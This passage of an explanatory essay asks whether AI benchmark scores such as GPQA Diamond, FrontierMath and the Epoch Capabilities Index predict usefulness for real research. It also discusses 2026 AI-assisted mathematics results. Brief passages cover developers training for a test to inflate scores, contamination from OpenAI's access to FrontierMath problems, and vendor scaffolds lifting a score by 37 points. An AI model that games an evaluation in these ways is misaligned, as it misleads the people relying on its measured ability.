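# Do AI benchmarks predict usefulness for research? Reasoning tests, agent task suites and tests of rigour compared

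## What research work demands and what a benchmark score records

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, governments and forecasters treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to a funding problem. By the late 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA had spent two decades funding AI research that promised a great deal, and it had no good way to tell whether the research was making progress. It settled on narrow problems, shared data, and performance measured on examples that the builders had not seen.

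That method shows whether one program does better than another on this problem. People now also use it to answer larger questions, including whether a model with a high score will be useful to a working researcher. A model is useful in this sense if it makes real research faster or better, after counting the time and effort the researcher spends checking and correcting its work. Whether a high score predicts this usefulness depends on what research consists of and what the score records.

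### The stages of a research project

The *Frascati Manual 2015*, the OECD's handbook for research statistics, counts an activity as research if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and transferable. Uncertainty is hard to build into a test, because a test question normally needs an answer that somebody already knows.

Suppose a small team wants to know whether deleting duplicate documents from the training data makes a language model better at arithmetic. The team first has to choose that question over fifty others, and there is no answer key for that choice. It may learn in a year that it chose badly, or never learn. The next step, reading the literature, is easy to check only in part. Anyone can confirm in minutes that a cited paper exists and contains the claim in question, but it is much harder to know whether the search missed a paper that had already settled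 the matter.

Designing the study is mostly judgment. For example, deleting duplicates from a dataset also shrinks it, so a careless comparison would confuse the two effects, and no program will detect the mistake. Feedback comes fastest when building and running the experiment, because the code crashes or it doesn't, the unit tests pass or fail, and the training curve falls or stays flat. Even so, code can run without errors and compute the wrong thing. In the analysis, a colleague can recompute an average in seconds, but someone has to defend the decision to drop or keep a training run that behaved oddly. Checking the results involves repeating the runs with new random seeds, which is mechanical, and thinking of rival explanations worth ruling out, which takes judgment. Software can check the write-up's references and formatting, but only a reader who knows the field can tell whether the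 evidence supports the conclusions.

Quick checks are therefore most common in the middle of a project and rarer at the start and end. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems built to do science, similarly finds that the field has good ways to measure execution, while independent checks are scarcest on what is worth studying and whether a result is real. The usual check on a new idea is an opinion about its novelty, which the survey ranks as the weakest signal. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which divides the academic life cycle into eight stages, adds that AI can often produce plausible output faster than it can show that the output is correct. At present, the researcher usually has to do the remaining checking.

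The research group Epoch AI has tried to list the work of one field, AI research, in more detail. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, sorts the job into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These contain more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. When a benchmark score rises, a list like this shows which parts of the job the gain covers and which it doesn't. Without one, forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure.

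Test builders face the same temptation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the network of national AI safety institutes), warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to test what a machine can score, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted to know.

### How a score comes about

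GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, makes a simple case. The evaluator puts each question and its four options into a prompt template, with an instruction to end on a letter, and picks settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The model writes out some reasoning and a letter. A short script finds the letter and compares it with the key: 1 for a match, 0 otherwise. Because the same model may answer differently next time, evaluators repeat the whole set; Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times. With *n* questions, *k* attempts at each, and *s*<sub>ij</sub> for the mark on attempt *j* at question *i*, the published score is the plain average:

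score = (1 / *nk*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub>

Evaluators run the same benchmark in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and finds that their wording and default temperatures differ. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score, because some hosts cut long answers short and the script then marks them wrong.

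Scores are harder to interpret when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a terminal, files and web search in a loop to carry out a task in many steps. The score then reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI regards the scaffold as the most influential choice in setting up such a test. Computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that tight limits favour an agent that writes lean code, while generous limits favour one that installs heavy software and uses brute force.

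The scoring rule also needs more thought. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. There are three kinds of grader. Program code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a good answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A second language model working from a rubric, a written list of points to look for, can grade a free-form report, but its scores vary and need to be compared with human ones. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Research output is hard for all three to grade because what counts as "comprehensive" or even "correct" depends on what the work is for, and experts disagree about it.

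Benchmarks can score repeated attempts at a task in different ways. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and gets three tries, the chance that at least one succeeds, which evaluators write as pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Which figure matters for research depends on whether the researcher can check the results. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can let the model make many attempts and keep one that works, so pass@k is the relevant number. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

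A single average also doesn't show which tasks a model fails or how consistently it fails them. A model that scores 50% might solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it might solve every task half the time. In the first case, a researcher can learn which tasks to give it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, offers a method for separating variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task. It also distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, which is less certain. If the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond count as a random sample from such a population, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about five and a half points either way (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 points). Repeating the same questions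 cannot remove the part of that uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions.

### Validity, saturation and contamination

Psychologists met most of these problems long ago with intelligence and personality tests, and AI evaluation has borrowed their vocabulary.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to work out neatly by hand. A benchmark built from AIME questions may be called a test of mathematical reasoning, but it would be a poor measure of how well a model handles large, awkward numbers.

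Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. To measure it for a bar exam, researchers would follow candidates into practice and compare their marks with the quality of their casework. The exam's content can give reason to doubt its predictive validity, but cannot settle the question. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who observed that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day.

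A benchmark could predict usefulness for research without resembling research at all, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Similarly, crossword scores might turn out to predict which students become good lawyers, even though crosswords don't measure legal skill. Such predictions are useful but fragile. They hold only as long as the two abilities keep rising together, and a developer who trains a model hard for the test can raise its score without making it better at research.

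A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that programs must identify, was once widely used to test new methods. Accuracy has since reached about 99.87%, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the field now treats it as essentially solved. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument with a limited range, which also can't measure differences below that range. If every task is too hard, a weak model and a very weak one both score zero.

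Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a student posts an exam with worked answers on a web forum and a developer's crawler collects the page, a model trained on it may do better on that exam than on a new one of equal difficulty. Keeping the questions private lowers the risk.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Going from a benchmark score to a decision to rely on a model takes several separate inferences, which Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for benchmarks in general. Applied to a science test, their chain runs from the questions asked to similar questions, then to other science benchmarks, then to scientific reasoning as such, and finally to the decision to use the model for a particular purpose. Each step needs its own evidence, and one failed step can undermine the decision even if the others are sound.

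The claim that a benchmark predicts usefulness can mean three things. It can mean that the benchmark ranks models correctly, so that the higher scorer is the more useful one. That is enough for choosing between two subscriptions at the same price. It can mean that the gap in scores shows how much more useful one model is than another, which a laboratory needs to know before it pays five times as much for the better model. Or it can mean that a model that reaches a certain score is good enough to be given the work. People who argue about benchmarks often switch between these meanings and treat evidence for correct ranking as if it also supported the other two claims.

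What a benchmark score records can be very different from what research work demands, as an invented example shows. A researcher gives each of three models the same ten jobs, each of which would take her four hours by hand. She spends an hour checking each result, and if it is unsound, she discards it and does the job herself.

| Model | Benchmark score | Jobs she accepts, out of ten | Hours saved, out of forty |
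|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | −2 |
| B | 80% | 3 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 6 | 14 |

The benchmark ranks the models in the right order, but the gaps between their scores don't match the gaps in time saved. B scores twenty points higher than A and saves her four more hours, while C scores only ten points higher than B and saves twelve more. The scores also don't show where a model becomes useful. Checking a job takes one hour and an accepted job saves four hours of work, so she has to accept more than a quarter of a model's jobs for it to save her time. That threshold falls somewhere between 60% and 80% on the benchmark. She can't stop checking even with C, which scores 90%, because four of its ten jobs were unsound and would now be part of her project if she had trusted it.

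Suppose next that the jobs come from a stage of research where each takes three hours to check. The scores and acceptances are unchanged, but using C now adds six hours to her work, B eighteen and A twenty-two. The scores still rank the three correctly, but she would do best to use none of them. The ranking can also be wrong. If each job takes one hour to check when B does it and two and a half when C does it, because C's work is longer and more intricate, B saves her two hours overall and C adds one.

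Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make a related statistical distinction in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. A test's reliability depends on the claim it is used to support, so a test that ranks systems reliably may not produce reliable absolute scores. They also ask whether the test is ranking complete systems or underlying models. A researcher who will use a product as it comes wants to compare complete systems, model and scaffold together. An advantage that depends on the scaffold is useful to her, but it is noise to someone who wants to know which underlying model is stronger.

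### The kinds of evaluation

Reasoning tests, such as the very difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath, set hard, self-contained questions and check the final answer. Agent task suites give agents whole tasks and score the resulting work. Some testers convert these results into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tests of rigour grade whether the work is sound, so a proof with a gap or a report that hides a failed experiment loses marks even when its final answer is right. In expert grading, specialists judge the work as they would a colleague's. Trials with researchers measure uplift, the change in what people achieve when they work with a model, so they come closest to measuring the quantity in the last column of the table.

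## Short-answer reasoning tests and the case of FrontierMath

Among reasoning tests, FrontierMath has the strongest case for predicting usefulness for research. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In less than two years, models went from solving about 2% of the benchmark to solving nearly all of its hardest part. Before the end of that period, AI had begun to settle well-known open questions in mathematics.

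### Inside a FrontierMath problem

Expert mathematicians write and vet FrontierMath's problems for Epoch AI. Since June 2026 the set has held 338 problems, all but twelve of them private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The other 43, in Tier 4, are at the level of research mathematics. The hardest problems take a specialist several days.

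The model gets one problem, a tool for running Python code, and a budget of a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer in its next message. It submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program checks the result and gives one point or none. The prompt also asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation earns no points.

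With this format, experts don't have to read hundreds of proofs for every new model, but problem writers can only use questions that end in a number or expression of this kind, which excludes much of mathematics. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, raised this limitation early on. Its author had found a discrepancy between his own results and the FrontierMath scores, and suspected that the kind of problem was the main cause.

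Guessing is less of a problem on FrontierMath than on a multiple-choice test, because problems can be written with answers too large or too intricate to guess by luck. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, gets about a quarter of the questions right.

A much easier problem of the same form shows what a mark measures. How many ways are there to paint the six faces of a cube, each in one of 1,000 colours, if two painted cubes count as the same when one can be rotated to match the other? The answer is 41,666,792,167,000,000. A solver is very unlikely to guess a seventeen-digit number, and no ordinary computer could go through all 10<sup>18</sup> paintings in the time allowed.

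A sound solution uses Burnside's lemma, a theorem by which the number of different cubes equals the average, over the cube's 24 rotations, of the number of paintings that each rotation leaves unchanged. With *n* colours, the "rotation" that does nothing leaves all *n*<sup>6</sup> paintings unchanged. A half-turn about an axis through two opposite faces keeps those two faces in place and swaps the other four in pairs, so it leaves *n*<sup>4</sup> unchanged, and there are three such half-turns. Six quarter-turns about the same axes and six half-turns about axes through opposite edges leave *n*<sup>3</sup> each. Eight turns about axes through opposite corners leave *n*<sup>2</sup> each. The total is

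N(*n*) = (*n*<sup>6</sup> + 3*n*<sup>4</sup> + 12*n*<sup>3</sup> + 8*n*<sup>2</sup>) / 24

and putting in *n* = 1,000 gives the number above.

A second solver might not think about rotations this way. It writes a program that counts the cubes one by one for zero to six colours and gets 0, 1, 10, 57, 240, 800 and 2,226. It assumes that these numbers follow a polynomial of degree six, fits one, and evaluates it at 1,000. The assumption happens to be true, so the answer is correct and earns the point, although the solver has no reason to believe its formula. A third solver writes the full argument from Burnside's lemma but makes a mistake in the final multiplication. It scores zero, though a colleague could fix the mistake in a minute.

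A large answer therefore rules out luck, but a model can still reach it through an unproved pattern or another shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, it seemed to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A mathematician working on the question would have welcomed the preprint, but the shortcut makes the correct answer weaker evidence of the reasoning that the author meant to test.

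### OpenAI's access and the faulty answers

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In the benchmark's first version, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest.

If OpenAI's models had learned from the problems the company could see, they should do better on those than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI tested this with GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Tier 4 figures also come from only 28 and 20 problems, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage, though a large one looks unlikely.

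Errors in the benchmark mattered more. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by June 12, when the corrected version came out. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems and dropped five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and dropped seven in Tier 4. These problems had already passed expert vetting, which suggests that it is hard to write a research-level question with a reliable answer.

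In Tier 4, the faults affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If the old answer key would have rejected correct solutions to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The true ceiling was probably somewhat higher, since some faults may not have changed the answer, but older Tier 4 scores still understate what the models could do. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly unchanged, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's notice. For a year, then, the benchmark was more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good they were.

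### From 2% to 98%

The well-known rise from 2% to 98% on FrontierMath combines scores from different versions of the benchmark and from different testers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the score for GPT-5 Pro, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the latest ones.

| Model | Period | Problems | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | November 2024 | Original set, before Tier 4 existed | about 2% | Epoch AI |
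| GPT-5 Pro | Autumn 2025 | Tier 4, first version | 13% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First half of 2026 | Tier 4, first version | 38% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Tier 4, corrected | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Tier 4, corrected | 97.6% | OpenAI |

The first row covers easier problems than the others, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was, while the corrections between the third and fourth rows make it look larger. Results also vary from run to run. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4 needed ten attempts per problem to reach the 38% that GPT-5.4 Pro reached in one.

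OpenAI's figure for Astra is its best at any effort setting, so a user on a lower setting may get less accurate results. The figure is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 Tier 4 problems that remain private. If so, OpenAI's access hardly matters for this score, because a model that missed only one of the 41 problems must have solved nearly all the held-out ones too.

### GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3

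Other reasoning tests give a less consistent picture of the same models. For GPQA Diamond, released in late 2023, several experts reviewed each question and tried questions from one another's fields to confirm, for example, that physicists struggle with the chemistry. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that this care helped the test last about two years before it was saturated. OpenAI's announcement lists six recent models on it, all scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. At scores this high, a test of 198 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, so it hardly separates them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is less than a point behind Astra on GPQA Diamond, but it scores 19% to Astra's 58% on an agent suite of tasks in a computer terminal.

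Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-written questions across many academic subjects, each with a short or multiple-choice answer. Models still score well below the maximum. With tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 65.0% and Astra gets 57.2%, but Astra leads by ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4. A researcher comparing the two models' reasoning would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

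ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in an unfamiliar environment instead of asking it written questions. The agent has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, infer the goal from sparse rewards, and plan how to reach it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. It ran Astra in its own scaffold, which changes two settings, and says the changes don't specifically target this benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored about 63% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The choice of scaffold changed the score by about 37 percentage points, so a buyer who plans to use the model in a different setup can't tell which figure applies.

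### Problems without an answer key

Every question in these tests has a known answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems instead consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI released a pilot version in January 2026 and expanded the set to 50 problems in July.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark asks for objects that are very hard to find but easy to test. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill such a grid, too many to search blindly, but a computer can check a finished grid by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

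Each problem comes with its own verifier of this kind, and an editorial board of mathematicians rates the problem's importance on a scale from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". The need for a verifier excludes many problems, because a program can confirm that an object has the right properties but usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems in the set have no solution of the kind it can check. The set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to problems like these.

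The benchmark has no headline percentage, because Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it. Its log shows that real research problems are awkward to score. The first problem that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it and failed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. Epoch AI later dropped the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. It also dropped two others whose verifiers might have rejected correct solutions.

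In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. A day earlier it had marked another problem, about a group called M<sub>23</sub>, as solved by humans, because the solvers could not say which ideas were theirs and which came from the AI they had used. By September Epoch AI had seen enough intermediate cases to add a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but didn't work alone, and it relabelled several problems. OpenAI is so far the only company to have bought access to the verifiers.

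Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a sister benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered both significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

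A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. With bigger budgets and more attempts, Astra raised its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000 across all attempts. It disproved one statement in all six attempts and proved two others in only one of three attempts.

Part of the gap between 98% and 3% comes from the rules, since a model that found a proof but couldn't finish writing it in Lean for $300 got no credit. But the rules probably don't explain most of the gap, because specialists have failed to solve these problems, while a Tier 4 problem has already been solved by its author. Solving two of the 68 may also be remarkable, since Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began.

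### Did the scores foretell the theorems?

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the note that launched the Open Problems pilot in January 2026, predicted from models' recent progress that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. In mid-2024, models had found school mathematics a challenge. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems meant only for top experts, and a few minor Erdős problems had been solved.

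The forecast came true sooner than almost anyone expected. On May 20 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) treats this as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model.

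Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related result. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

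In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Scientific American covered the result in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Astra itself helped with a result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. In October, OpenAI released several hundred results at once.

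On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, proves the right statement, and is accepted by several independent proof checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

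This is the strongest evidence that reasoning tests can predict usefulness for research. Sceptics had reason to think that FrontierMath rewarded skill at questions with neat answers, and that this skill would not help with a problem that had no known answer. If so, scores could have reached 98% without any new theorems. People who relied on other signs predicted badly. Williams notes that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

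It is less clear how much of this applies to a researcher choosing a model. Most of the systems that produced the best-known results were unavailable outside the companies. The Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model and the progress on the zeros from an unreleased one. AI companies have also disclosed little about how they got their results. A list of theorems without a list of failed attempts can't show how often a model succeeds, which is why Epoch AI wanted a fixed set of problems for calculating a success rate.

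The amount of human guidance differed too. Quanta Magazine, as summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt, with the months of expert guidance Alpöge gave. In the statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, can't tell how much of Alpöge's run of results is due to skill with AI and how much to better models and more computing power, but supposes that both played a part.

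The ranking of models on Tier 4 doesn't quite match their research results either. The most famous theorem of the year came from work with Claude, yet the public Claude models trail Astra by ten points on Tier 4. Alpöge may have used a stronger Claude than the public ones, or the mathematician and the months of work may matter more at this level than ten points on a test. The ranking did hold on the Erdős problems, where the top scorer on Tier 4 was the only model to solve anything, but two problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

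More ordinary evidence comes from mathematicians' own papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to disclose AI use. Even so, many mathematicians now find the models worth using for their own research, in the field where test scores improved most.

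### What follows from a correct answer

Burnham argues that, unless the developer cheated, a model that does well on GPQA Diamond will also do well on other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but that inferring more is risky. His colleague Tom Adamczewski finds that people, himself included, keep inferring more. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than those seen when models scored about 50%.

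By Burnham's rule, Astra's Tier 4 score supports the claim that the model will very probably find the answer to a precise mathematical question, even one that would take a specialist days, if the answer is definite and a program can compute or compare it. Mathematicians often have such questions, for instance when they test a conjecture on a difficult case or need the value of some quantity before they can go on. The score is much weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics, and Astra is behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined index for software engineering.

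Even in mathematics, the mark doesn't reflect the argument, as the solver who fitted a polynomial to seven numbers showed. The Riemann proof has the opposite problem, because its argument is complete but hard to learn anything from. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with the help of several AI models. His draft of November 22 is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Three days later, a team at Anthropic cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, which should help. Persiflage keeps telling students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not being first to prove something by pressing a button.

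A FrontierMath score also doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good problem. Experts have already judged each question worth asking, and each is known to have an answer that fits in a short program. Mathematicians also chose the Open Problems and the Erdős problems, and Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years ago. The successes in 2026 that came from working through lists of known problems are not evidence that a model can tell which new question deserves a year of work.

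The score also leaves out the work of checking answers, because the test comes with an answer key. Outside the test, somebody has to do that work. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

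## How well scores predict other scores

A FrontierMath score helps a chemist choose a model only if models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at other things. They usually do score higher on other tests. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models that had run on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks give the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

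### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single unobserved quantity, the general factor, contributes to the results on every test, and that specific skills and luck account for the rest. A general factor summarises the correlations but does not show what causes them.

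Model size is one likely reason that a language model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others. Larger models trained on more text with more computing power tend to be better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the "abilities" researchers extract from benchmark results with standard factor models are often proxies for model size. That is a problem for construct validity, because a "reasoning" score that mostly tracks a model's parameter count is a poor measure of reasoning. Kearns instead assumes that size influences ability and that ability influences scores, which also contain measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this approach removed the dominant factor that had tracked size. It also predicted scores on held-out tests better than an approach based on scaling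 laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

Benchmark scores may also correlate because developers work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for work on all of them because customers want them all.

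In the deep world, a model would get better at research as its test scores rose, even if nobody had trained it for research. In the contingent world, it would improve only at the parts of research that developers had worked to improve, which are likely to be the parts that a program can check.

The essay leans slightly towards the contingent world, in which skills improve together because developers work on each of them. Anthropic focused on agents that write code, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if improving some skills improved all the others. A good test would be whether scores on a new benchmark of an unusual skill follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for it. Benchmarks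 on which top models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, an old model and a new one often have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model estimated from many benchmarks at once. The central equation is

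expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

On a benchmark with α = 1 and *D* = 3, models with abilities of 1, 3 and 5 have *C* − *D* equal to −2, 0 and 2, so their expected scores are about 12%, 50% and 88%. A model with ability 7 should score about 98%. Raising ability from 5 to 7 therefore adds only ten points, compared with 38 for raising it from 3 to 5, because there are few questions left that the models get wrong. If the slope α were 2, the first three models would score about 2%, 50% and 98%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well near its own difficulty and saturates quickly.

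The equation also allows comparisons between models that have never been run on the same benchmark. Suppose one model scores 88% on this benchmark, and a second scores 50% on a harder one with α = 1 and *D* = 6. Their abilities are then 5 and 6, and the second model should score about 95% on the easier benchmark. This comparison requires results from other models that have been run on both benchmarks, to estimate how much harder one is than the other.

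Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values whose predictions came closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all and doubling the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, in December 2025, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The public index uses bigger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet defined as 130 and GPT-5 as 150 (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

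One number per model, its estimated ability, fits the data well. The equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also used estimated ability to predict time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had a measured time horizon and tested it on the rest. Estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and 62% for the median single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing faults in software, predicted time horizons less well on its own than guessing the average. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models, where such a high figure can easily be luck.

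This is good evidence for combining benchmarks, though a time horizon is itself a test result. The index also depends on which benchmarks its builders chose. The 38 benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one of them into two equal halves would effectively double its weight. If none of them rewards a careful account of a failed experiment, giving one won't raise a model's score.

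### A second factor and the sub-indices

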